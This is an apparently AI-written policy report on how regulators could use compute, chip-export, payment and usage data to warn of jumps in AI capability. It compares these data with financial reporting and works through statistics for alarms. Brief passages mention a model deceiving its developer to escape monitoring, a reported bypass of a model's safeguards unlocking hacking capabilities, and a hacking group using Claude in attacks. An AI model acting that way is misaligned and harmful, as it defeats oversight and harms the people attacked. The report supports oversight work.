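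Licence applications and self-reported violations could give BIS a one-off picture of Chinese use of foreign data centres, fuller than any it has had but mostly of past use. Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define the phrase, though it may well mean more than 12 million TPP. BIS also now claims that an older rule already required a licence when a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it wants violators to report themselves.

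The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate text, images or software, so someone will have to check that a cluster registered for recommendations isn't training a language model. The workload classifiers that researchers have tested could be used for this, although the public accounts of the rule don't mention them.

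### A monthly count of chips

The rule's only regular reports come from a separate provision. Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence because BIS thinks smugglers are especially likely to divert them from there. A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the US is exempt, provided that the exporter files monthly reports. A summary in the National Law Review (2026) lists what each report contains:

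- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the product's export-control category, name and stock number;
- its TPP, the quantity and the date.

The report is due on the first business day of the following month. If chips usually go into use about a quarter after a sale, as Epoch AI assumes, BIS will typically learn about them two or three months before they are used. That is sooner than an investor would learn of the sales from the chip maker's quarterly accounts, and the report also identifies the recipient.

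Suppose a report shows that an American cloud company has received 1,000 of the racks in the table above for a site in Malaysia. Together they have about 2.6 billion TPP, or 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second in 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, the site could do about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. An official could calculate this within minutes, without relying on data about cooling fans or the price of a loan. The estimate would still be a maximum for the site, because the report doesn't cover what the racks do after they arrive.

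A bigger limitation for early warning is that the rule doesn't cover chips in American data centres, because they haven't been exported. The three largest working AI data centres on Epoch AI's list for November 2026 (New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene) are all in the US. BIS will receive a monthly count of the chips that an American company installs in Thailand, but not of those it installs in Texas, where OpenAI trained Astra.

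*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule mentions models that could help to develop weapons or run cyberattacks, so the concern behind those restrictions is capability, but nobody has to report what a model can do.

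The reports might not last in their present form. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of the rule, because BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it that authority. The House passed it in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but by mid-November it had not become law. If a court decided that BIS needed the law first, the controls on rented compute would be most at risk. The monthly reports might survive, because they concern physical shipments.

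### Chips that report where they are

A paper report shows where an exporter sent a chip, but the chip may have moved since. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that could help locate chips after delivery. Customers install it themselves, and it shows them their chips' location, power use, utilisation and faults. According to press reports at the time, the location check relies on the delay in messages between a chip and Nvidia's servers. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply puts a limit on how far away the chip can be.

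Nvidia's software could eventually give a supervisor something much closer to a live inventory. Its utilisation data would be even more useful, because they show whether a cluster is idle or busy. But Nvidia built the service for customers who want to manage their machines. The data go to the customer and Nvidia, not to an authority, and a smuggler would not install the software.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips and require exporters to tell BIS if they learn that a chip has been diverted. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade body, opposed the bill in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), calling the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It objects to a law requiring them in every chip, so it doesn't rule out voluntary schemes like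 Nvidia's. Either kind of scheme would be meant to catch smuggling and wouldn't cover chips in American data centres.

### Early access by agreement

The US government relies on voluntary agreements for evidence about capability itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, can evaluate some companies' models before release. Its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* reports that those three companies made similar agreements in May 2026. They would reportedly supply models with some or all safeguards switched off, so that testers could find out what the models can do, including tasks they would normally refuse.

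CAISI's testing is more useful for early warning than a chip count because it measures capability directly. But the agreements don't provide regular data on compute or usage. CAISI can test a model only when the developer offers it, and by then the developer has probably known about the model's main strengths for weeks. A company could also delay access or leave the scheme, which would be hard if access were a legal duty.

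An executive order of 2 June 2026 built on this approach. According to Mondaq (2026), it created a way for government and industry to cooperate voluntarily on the deployment of frontier models. It did not bring back the 2023 reporting duties.

### The EU's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act can require a developer to notify an authority before a model is finished. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a model counts as having systemic risk, and its developer must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

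Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will meet it. The second condition matters more for early warning. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, so a developer that waited until it passed the threshold would notify the Commission by around day 17 of training at the latest. Because developers allocate compute long before a run starts, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines expect them to estimate the total in advance and to notify the Commission if the estimate is over the threshold. The notice for a large model could then arrive before training begins.

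The notice must include enough information to show that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means an estimate of its FLOP. The guidelines accept an estimate that the developer believes is accurate within 30%. An outsider's estimate would be much less accurate, but a 30% error is already tiny compared with the 6.4-fold margin between compute and performance in Mertens and colleagues' data. Developers also give this notice only once per model. Every leading developer's next flagship is likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Commission mostly learns that another large model is coming, which it would have expected. It would learn more if developers had to give separate notice at 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

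The AI Act's reporting rules have a gap for models that a company keeps to itself. The Act applies when a developer puts a model on the EU market, and its introductory text excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer that plans to sell a model later has good reason to notify the Commission early, but one that trains a model only to speed up its own research could argue that it has nothing to report.

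### When users count as evidence

The Commission can also designate a model below the FLOP threshold as subject to the EU's stricter rules, after considering the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the compute (or an indication of it, such as cost or energy use), the types of input and output, and benchmark results. They also include two measures of use, the number of registered end users and the model's reach in the EU market. The Act presumes that reach is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

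This criterion is unusual because few laws treat usage as a reason to look more closely at a model. It is based on how many people a model could affect, not how capable the model is. A mediocre model that is sold well could pass 10,000 business users while a much stronger one in restricted preview had only a few dozen. The count can only begin after release. It would also have been a poor way to find R1, since people could download and run the model without registering and nobody has a full count of its users.

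The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Commission, can help identify such models. Under Article 90, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name the developer's contact point and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then investigate. The panel could base an alert on any evidence, including compute estimates combined with surprising test results, so these alerts are the closest thing in EU law to a way of reporting weak evidence. But the panel can't demand a company's records itself, so it has to ask the Commission to do so and justify the request.

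Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information, including the FLOP, training time and energy use that developers must record for each model. It can also run its own tests through an API or ask for deeper access, such as to source code. A developer that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission can request information only to check whether a developer complies with the Act, so a monthly request to every developer for its latest internal test scores would be difficult to justify.

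Under its energy-efficiency rules, the EU also requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy use, installed IT power, computing capacity and data traffic every year. The rules are meant to save energy, and the public sees only aggregated figures. Because reports are annual, a developer could train several models in a new data centre before its first figures arrived. An AI regulator could still use the database to find large sites in Europe that satellite analysts have missed.

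### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Counting these later stages avoids some of the undercounting that let o1's extra training go unnoticed, although o1 was probably still far below the threshold. The strictest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

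Those developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and tells the office about. This is one of the few legal duties anywhere that specifically cover models in use before release. But the law is vague, which Charnock and colleagues criticise, so a developer could write about risk at length without mentioning that a new model had done much better than the last one.

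Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the reporting schedule matters. Anthropic used it internally for 42 days before announcing it. A quarter has about 91 days, so if the due date fell at random, there was about a 46% chance that a quarterly summary would have been due in that period. An authority that relied on quarterly summaries would have been more likely than not to read about the model in the news first. A monthly schedule would have guaranteed a summary before the announcement, though it might not have described the model's new skills.

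Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, and alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents listed in the law involve injury, death or a catastrophe that has already begun. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Such deception could well be a sign of a new capability, but it will be reported only if the developer notices it. SB 53 also requires a public transparency report by the day a new model is released. This is too late to help forecast what the model can do, but the report is useful for checking earlier forecasts.

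New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has similar aims. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so its officials are used to asking for regular figures. The law's incident reports, however, would arrive after something had gone wrong.

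### The UK, China and Malaysia

No UK law requires developers to report training compute or API traffic. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models by agreement, often before release, much as CAISI does in the US. Because officials don't rely on compute figures, it matters less that the UK has no technical way to check them, as Ansari found. But officials would have little idea that a developer was about to finish an unusually large training run unless the developer told them.

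China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithm with the internet regulator before they release a generative AI service to the public, if the service could influence public opinion. This filing deals mainly with training data, banned content and how the service refuses harmful requests. It has no threshold for training compute, and its main purpose is to control the service's output. Companies don't have to file for models they use only internally. China's industry ministry publishes national totals for computing capacity, which it uses for industrial planning, but these totals can't be traced to any one developer's next model.

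Malaysia may soon collect data that are more useful for monitoring compute. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Comparing the two figures would be a simple check. A data centre that had imported 10,000 chips but drew only enough power for 2,000 would have to explain where the other 8,000 were. The requirement is probably aimed at smuggling, but the same comparison would also show when a large cluster had started running.

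### How much arrives in time?

The table leaves out schemes that never took effect.

| Duty or agreement | Who reports to whom | What | How often | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US monthly chip reports | Exporter to BIS | Parties, destination, product, TPP, quantity | Monthly, for shipments to American companies in five countries | Export control |
| US customer checks | Data centre to chip seller; BIS on request | Ownership of customers, how the data centre checks them | Before a sale | Export control |
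| CAISI agreements | Developer to CAISI | Access to a model | When the developer has a new model | Warning of dangerous capability |
| EU notification | Developer to Commission | Evidence that training will pass, or has passed, 10²⁵ FLOP | Once per model, within two weeks | Compliance |
| EU data-centre reporting | Operator to national authorities or an EU database | Energy use, IT power, capacity, traffic | Yearly | Energy saving |
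| California summaries | Large developer to Office of Emergency Services | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or as the developer proposes | Safety oversight |
| California incident reports | Developer to Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Incident response |
| New York incident reports, from 2027 | Large developer to the new state office | Safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Incident response |

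Only the EU's notification can be expected to reach an authority before a developer has a finished model. It may come months before release, but it contains a compute estimate and no test results. CAISI's access and California's summaries can both come before release and cover what a model can do, but CAISI's access depends on the developer's goodwill, and California's summaries follow a schedule that may be too slow. The chip reports can arrive before the hardware is in use, but they cover the wrong places.

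No single authority receives all of these records. BIS has the exporter's reports, the Commission has the FLOP estimate, and a California emergency agency has the risk summary. Each could ask better questions if it had the others' records, but the laws have different purposes and secrecy rules, and a record one authority collected for export control may be hard for another to use in judging safety.

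No authority is publicly known to have acted because compute or usage data pointed to a new capability. The best-known American intervention began with a tip. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the US. Mondaq cites reports that another American company had warned senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards that would give users access to the models' full hacking capabilities. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

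The models were already in use when Commerce acted, and much of the harm from the delay fell on customers. One customer, a company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. A case on 26 June went better because another developer, which Mondaq doesn't name, had chosen to show the government what its next models could do before launching them. At the government's request, the developer released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

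## How do these data differ from financial transaction data?

Banks have had to report large cash transactions to the US government since 1972. Many proposals for monitoring compute borrow from banking rules: a reporting threshold, identity checks on customers, and penalties for splitting a transaction to stay under it. Financial authorities have used transaction reports long enough to learn where they fail.

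### What financial authorities receive

American banks send two main kinds of report to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. They file a currency transaction report when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in one day. They file a suspicious activity report when they identify a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The cash report is automatic, whereas the suspicious activity report depends on the bank's judgement. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports.

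Market regulators receive records of trades whether or not anyone finds the trades suspicious. After the 2008 financial crisis, the major economies agreed that firms should report derivatives to central databases called trade repositories. (A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate.) In the US, the Consolidated Audit Trail collects every order, change, cancellation and trade in listed shares and options, normally by the next morning. Regulators can use it to reconstruct a market crash order by order.

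These are all transaction data, meaning records of individual payments and trades. The financial evidence in AI monitoring is mostly financing data, such as funding rounds, leases and the loans behind Anthropic's chips. An official can use financing data to see what a company may be able to buy, but needs transaction data to see what it is paying for now. Financing deals are also few and individually negotiated, so an official has to read each contract before combining it with other data.

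### A swap and a training run

Suppose a Dutch pension fund and a German bank agree a ten-year interest-rate swap on €50 million. The fund will pay the bank a fixed 2.5% a year, and the bank will pay the fund a rate that follows the market. Neither side lends the other the €50 million, which is used only to calculate the payments.

Under EU rules, both sides must report the swap to a trade repository by the end of the next working day. Each report uses standard codes to identify the parties (a 20-character legal entity identifier, or LEI, for each), the type of contract (a product identifier) and the swap itself (a transaction identifier, the same in both reports). The repository pairs the two reports and compares the details, which would reveal a mistake if the bank had entered €50 million and the fund €5 million. Regulators can also use the bank's LEI to add up its swaps with everyone else.

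Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips in its own data centre. The run has no counterparty, so no other company has to record it. The developer decides when the run begins and ends. It may restart the run from a saved copy or branch it into several versions, and engineers could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as one run or three. The resulting model has no standard identifier and perhaps no public name, like the unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The closest thing to an independent record is the electricity company's meter, but it measures power for the whole site.

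A rented cluster is more like the swap, because the provider's bill should match the developer's own record of chip-hours. A match confirms how much compute the developer used, but not what the model can do.

Even requiring both sides of a trade to report it doesn't guarantee good data. In the early years of the EU's system, many reports had no matching report from the other side, in some cases because the two firms had given the same trade different identifiers. American rules generally require only one side of a swap to report, which avoids mismatches but leaves no second report to check the first against.

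### Point by point

| Point of comparison | Financial transaction data | Compute and usage data |
|---|---|---|
| What the record captures | Often the exposure or the crime itself | Mostly an input to a model, or its use |
| Unit | Money, whose value changes slowly | FLOP or tokens, which yield more capability each year |
| Identifiers | Account numbers; standard codes for firms, products and trades | Account names and chip serial numbers; no standard code for a run or a model |
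| Second party | The bank, or the other side of the trade | The provider, if the developer rents |
| Collection point | FinCEN, trade repositories, the audit trail | Several agencies with different purposes; most records stay with companies |
| Frequency | Next day for trades, usually within weeks for banks' reports | Monthly for some chip exports, once per model in the EU |
| Number of events | Millions of bank reports a year; billions of market events a day | Perhaps a few dozen very large training runs a year |
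| Known outcomes | Thousands of arrests and convictions a year | A handful of capability jumps |

The first row matters most. A regulator who adds up a bank's swaps is measuring positions that could themselves ruin the bank, while one who adds up FLOP is measuring something that usually, but not always, goes with capability. Some financial records are also indirect. Most cash reports describe lawful business, so they are weak proxies for crime. And some API records capture the harm directly. When a hacking group used Claude to break into companies, the requests in Anthropic's logs were part of the attack. A developer's report of such a case is the closest equivalent to a suspicious activity report.

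Money is a steadier unit than compute, though inflation erodes it. The Treasury has never raised the $10,000 threshold for cash reports. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) calculates that the equivalent in 2023 was about $72,880, so the threshold had lost value by a factor of 7.3 in 51 years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the lowest of the common estimates, the compute needed for a given capability falls by the same factor in about 22 months. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, which would shorten that to about ten months.

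As prices rise, the $10,000 threshold for cash reports catches more ordinary shopkeepers. According to GAO, adjusting it for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% a year since 2014. A fixed FLOP threshold instead misses increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a correction similar to an inflation adjustment: the authority would adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. This is sensible, but the authority could make the change only after someone had built and tested the more efficient model.

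How well anyone can test an alarm depends on the figures in the last two rows of the table. In fiscal year 2025, the FBI arrested 5,957 people whom it had linked to bank reports, and courts convicted 2,795. An analyst with access to those cases could check whether a proposed warning sign appeared more often in the accounts of people convicted than in other accounts. For AI, the reconstruction of 2024 to 2026 included five models and could produce a verdict for only four. The small number does let officials investigate every very large training run individually. Bank supervisors could not do that with 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, or about 13,000 a day.

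### What payments for AI can show

Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills, uses transaction data to publish an index of what American businesses pay for AI. It counts a business as an adopter in any month in which the business pays for an AI product, and it identifies the product from the merchant's name and the line items on receipts and bills. Ramp (2026) reported that 55.9% of the more than 85,000 businesses in its sample were adopters in September 2026.

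Such an index is attractive to a regulator because it covers competing developers on the same basis and relies on customers' payments rather than developers' claims about themselves. It is also better than a survey. Ramp (2025) criticises the US Census Bureau for asking businesses whether they use AI "to produce goods and services", a question that a firm with an AI sales chatbot might answer yes or no.

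The adoption rate is a poor guide to capability, because a firm with one cheap subscription counts as much as one that has handed most of its programming to AI. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) reported that adoption had stuck at 45% in November 2025. Ramp's economist noted that the earlier rise had coincided with a step-change in what models could do, and thought the effect had faded. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving almost twice as fast since October 2025. The index was therefore flat when the acceleration had barely begun, and would have been misleading as a measure of capability.

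Spending by the heaviest users is probably more informative. Among the top 1% of paying firms, median spending rose by 12% between August and September 2026, to $9,567.53 per employee per month. The median for all paying firms was $15.70. A firm that spends more on AI per employee than many workers earn has presumably found that the models can do valuable work, though it may simply have bought a lot of tokens to process data.

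Ramp also imports usage records from some customers' AI accounts, so it can compare what these firms pay with what they receive. Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October 2026, their token spending rose by 8.9% and their token volume by 37.1%. Ramp gives each developer's share of both totals, which allows a further calculation:

growth in spending on OpenAI = 1.089 × (35.1 ÷ 44.2) ≈ 0.86

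| Developer | Change in spending | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +28% | +46% |
| OpenAI | −14% | +27% |

An official who saw only the payments would have thought that these firms were using OpenAI's models less. They were using them about a quarter more, but at lower prices. The table implies that OpenAI's average price fell by 32%, while Ramp's own price series shows a 42% fall, so Ramp probably weights the prices differently. Officials therefore need token counts as well as payment records, though a rise in tokens can have many causes besides a better model.

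Ramp acknowledges that its customers lean towards fast-growing firms that are keen on technology. The index misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, and the firms in the token data are not a representative sample of Ramp's customers. Indexes also differ in the spending they count, so a regulator could not add them together or substitute one for another. Stanford Computer Science's *AI Spend Index* covers only spending on software engineering and leaves out GPU infrastructure, whereas Ramp's measure of AI spending includes rented GPUs, according to TechInformed (2026).

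Above all, an index like this describes the customers of AI companies. Payments from developers to cloud companies are more relevant for warning of a new model. An unusually large invoice for chip-hours would show within about a month that a developer was using more compute, much sooner than its quarterly accounts would. The authority would need to get that invoice from the developer or the cloud company, and would still have to ask what the chips were used for.

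### Millions of reports, most of them unread

Finance has better data than AI, but authorities use little of it. Banks filed about 167 million cash reports between 2014 and 2023, and GAO found that law enforcement agencies accessed only 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. The share that anyone read may be even lower, because agents can download up to 5,000 reports at a time. But some agencies also search copies in their own systems, and the 5.4% doesn't include those searches.

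Few suspicious activity reports lead to a follow-up. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of banks by their lobby group, the Bank Policy Institute, found that in 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the banks that tracked follow-ups, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. If that rate held for all the banks surveyed, about one alert in 625 would have led to a follow-up. The banks want lighter rules, so they have a reason to stress such figures. Investigators can also use a report without contacting the bank that filed it.

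FinCEN's own figures look far better. In fiscal year 2025, 88.6% of the cases opened by the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, had at least one bank report about the main suspect. This is compatible with the earlier figures because most cases can have a report even if most reports never lead to a case. Only 11.7% of the IRS investigations began with a report. Investigators mainly use the database to look up people they already suspect.

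Compute records may well turn out the same way. A provider's logs could be very useful to an official who already has a question, such as whether a developer's account of a training run is true, even if the logs seldom prompt an investigation. A system for answering such questions would need to store records for years and make them easy to search, while a system for spotting new problems would need fewer records, delivered quickly, and staff with time to read them.

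Financial authorities have also neglected to find out which reports help. GAO estimates that only 13% of law enforcement agencies track their use of cash reports, and of the 23 agencies that described how they did so, just two measured results such as convictions. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) adds that FinCEN can't give banks feedback on suspicious activity reports because agencies usually don't record whether the reports were useful. Banks may be fined for missing a report but aren't told which reports were worthless, so they have little reason to file fewer, better ones. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed to let financial institutions concentrate on their higher-risk areas.

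Collecting everything is also slow and expensive. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the rule for the Consolidated Audit Trail in 2012, two years after the "flash crash", in which American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Brokers began reporting in 2020, and the final phase came in 2024. By then the central database cost roughly $200 million a year to run. On the same schedule, an AI record system ordered when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would be complete in 2034.

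### Know your customer, for compute

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to adapt banking rules to AI. It proposes that the US require compute providers to check large customers as banks do, partly to close gaps in export controls and partly to warn the government of sudden advances in capability.

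The provider would first convert the chip-hours it bills into each customer's total FLOP. The threshold would start at about the compute used for GPT-4, and government and industry would review it regularly. Warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold would prompt the provider to begin its checks, and a customer that reached the threshold before completing them would lose access.

To pass, the customer would have to provide proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and the identities of its beneficial owners (the people who control it or own at least 25%). It would also have to explain in general terms what the compute was for. The provider would check the information against official registers and watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose. It would report customers to the government if they matched an official "high-risk" profile, for example because they had strong links to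 a country of concern or no clear source of funding.

Banks' identity checks would also work well for compute providers. A company that rents thousands of chips normally has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff, and it has already given most of the same documents to its bank. Compute providers have an advantage over banks because they deliver their product hour by hour and can stop at any moment, whereas money is much harder to recover once it has been sent. Victims reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to FinCEN's rapid response programme in fiscal year 2025, and the authorities and banks it works with froze only half of it.

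Shell companies, which exist mainly to hide ownership, remain a weakness. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US register of company owners would help, but GAO (2026) reports that a March 2025 rule exempted about 99% of the entities previously required to register. Providers would have to investigate ownership themselves or rely on what customers tell them.

Experience in banking also shows that a threshold encourages evasion. Customers learned to split cash deposits so that each stayed under $10,000, a practice known as structuring, and Congress made it a crime. The compute equivalent is to divide a training run among several providers. But evasion can itself be detected. Banks reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring every year from 2019 to 2023, and many officials told GAO that the cash rule is useful because criminals trying to avoid it behave in ways that are easier to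 spot.

One American scheme that would be worth copying lets banks share information about possible money laundering, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered for it. Compute providers have no such arrangement, and Egan and Heim warn that competition law may restrict one. They suggest official guidance on what is legal, and a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

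Under the other scheme, an investigator submits a suspect's name and FinCEN asks financial institutions nationwide whether they hold an account for that person. FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests in fiscal year 2025 and received 64,259 positive replies. An AI regulator could similarly send a company's name to every large compute provider and ask how much compute each had rented to that company. Adding up the replies would reveal a run split among providers without giving the regulator permanent access to everyone's records.

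Neither scheme will work if providers can safely ignore it. Egan and Heim write that regulators failed to enforce the American reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025.

Egan and Heim leave open whether the scheme should cover developers that use their own data centres. Such a developer would be its own customer, so the "know your customer" identity check would be pointless. Only the duties to keep records and report would still have a purpose.

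### Suspicious compared with what?

A bank can recognise a suspicious payment because it has many ordinary ones to compare it with. If a café that usually deposits $8,000 a week deposits $200,000 one week, the bank can compare that with what cafés of that size normally earn. The bank also knows what crime it is looking for.

There is no such baseline for frontier training runs, which are legal, few in number and usually each bigger than the last. Egan and Heim's high-risk profile could include a request for significantly more compute than developers typically use for current cutting-edge models. Because frontier training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, a leading developer's normal next model could match that description. Of the five capability jumps from 2024 to 2026, this test would probably have flagged GPT-6 Astra and missed o1, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Too little is known about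 Claude Mythos Preview to say whether it would have been flagged. The test would probably also have raised a false alarm over GPT-4.5.

Identity checks don't help with those cases either. Oracle and Amazon already know that OpenAI and Anthropic are their customers and that both train frontier models, so an official would learn nothing about the next model from a verified address and a list of directors. The checks are much more useful for an unknown customer, which might be a front for a company under export restrictions.

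Suspicion is a workable standard if it concerns a customer's honesty. A provider can reasonably report a customer that says it runs a chatbot service while its chips show the regular power cycle of training, or one that rents 50,000 chips and can't explain who is paying for them. In both cases the provider compares what the customer says with what it does, so it doesn't need to know what normal frontier development looks like. These checks would catch concealment, which a regulator should want to know about. But an honest customer with a surprising model would pass them, and most of the capability jumps from 2024 to 2026 came from well-known companies that rented compute openly.

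## How could a supervisor combine the signals and decide when to act?

An AI regulator could sensibly start with the method economists use to try to predict financial crises. Economists face much the same problem, because crises are rare and no single statistic predicts them reliably.

### Counting hits and false alarms

The method comes from *Leading indicators of currency crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998). An analyst defines the event, such as a currency crisis, and a warning window (24 months in that paper). The analyst then sets a threshold for each indicator, such as a fall in exports of a certain size, and treats any value beyond it as a warning. A warning is a hit if a crisis follows within the window and a false alarm if none does. A crisis that came without a warning is a miss. A more sensitive threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms, so the analyst uses past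 data to find a compromise.

The usual score for an indicator is its noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = share of ordinary periods with a false alarm ÷ share of events caught

An indicator that fires at random has a ratio of about 1, and lower is better. *Evaluating EWIs*, a note on early warning indicators from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), uses the threshold with the lowest ratio among those that catch at least two thirds of crises. Without that condition, an analyst could get a low ratio from a threshold so strict that it missed nearly every crisis. According to the note, nobody knows how policymakers weigh a missed crisis against a false alarm. *What do EWIs tell us?*, also from the BIS, therefore uses two thresholds. A red alert has to catch at least two thirds of past crises, while an amber alert has to catch at least 90% and goes off more often.

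An AI regulator could define the event as a rise of more than five points within a quarter in a developer's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the window as the following two quarters. It would have few events to test an indicator against, since the reconstruction of 2024 to 2026 had five capability jumps. If an indicator had caught four of the five, the 95% interval for its true hit rate would run from 28% to 99%, so it might miss almost three-quarters of future jumps or almost none. Samples are small even in finance, where one BIS test of credit measures covered 33 crises, according to the magazine CFO. If an indicator had caught 26 of 33, the interval would be roughly 61% to 91%.

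At the recent pace, collecting 33 jumps would take about 15 years, and developers would have changed their methods several times by then. Jumps by different developers also aren't independent, since DeepSeek and other developers learned from o1 that its method worked. More data would help less than one might hope. Edison tested the currency-crisis system for the Federal Reserve in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* and found that it anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 but had several weaknesses. So an AI regulator will have to set its thresholds largely by judgement, and the figures in the next example are assumptions.

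### What one alarm is worth

Suppose each developer makes a jump in 10% of quarters. This is close to the recent rate if there are about six leading developers, because five jumps in nine quarters is 5 out of 54 developer-quarters, or 9%. Suppose also that a signal, such as an unusually large chip order, catches 80% of jumps and gives a false alarm in 20% of quarters without a jump. Its noise-to-signal ratio is 20% divided by 80%, or 0.25.

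In 100 quarters there would be 10 jumps and 90 ordinary quarters. The signal would fire before 8 of the jumps and in 18 of the ordinary quarters, so 18 of its 26 alarms would be false. An alarm would still raise the official's estimate of the chance of a jump from 10% to 31%.

The same calculation is easier with odds. The official starts at 1 to 9, and each alarm multiplies the odds by 80 ÷ 20, or 4. One alarm gives 4 to 9, which is a 31% chance. A second, independent alarm gives 16 to 9, or 64%, and a third gives 64 to 9, or 88%. A signal that doesn't fire divides the odds by 4, so one alarm and one signal that doesn't fire leave the chance at 10%.

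Multiplying is only valid if the second signal's mistakes are independent of the first's. If the second signal just repeats the first, the chance stays at 31%, however many times it repeats. If it copies the first half the time and is independent the other half, two alarms raise the chance to only 40%.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Jumps caught | Ordinary quarters with a false alarm | Chance of a jump after an alarm |
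|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Either of two independent signals | 96% | 36% | 23% |
| Both of two independent signals | 64% | 4% | 64% |
| Both, but the second copies the first | 80% | 20% | 31% |

A regulator could issue an amber alert when either signal raises an alarm and a red alert when both do. This comes close to the BIS's targets of catching 90% of crises at amber and two thirds at red. Requiring two independent alarms cuts false alarms by a factor of five but misses more than a third of the jumps.

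With six developers, one signal would produce about six alarms a year, four of them false. A small office could follow up every one.

### One plan seen three times

Loans, chip orders and power contracts can all come from the same project, in which case they are not independent signals. Anthropic's planned $50 billion buildout, for example, needed chips, buildings, electricity and the money to pay for them. An official who treated three such records as independent would put the chance of a jump in capability at 88%, when the right figure is probably not much above 31%. All three would be false alarms if Anthropic used the hardware to serve customers, or if the model it trained there turned out to be ordinary.

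Collecting all three is still worthwhile, because together they can show whether an announced project is really going ahead.

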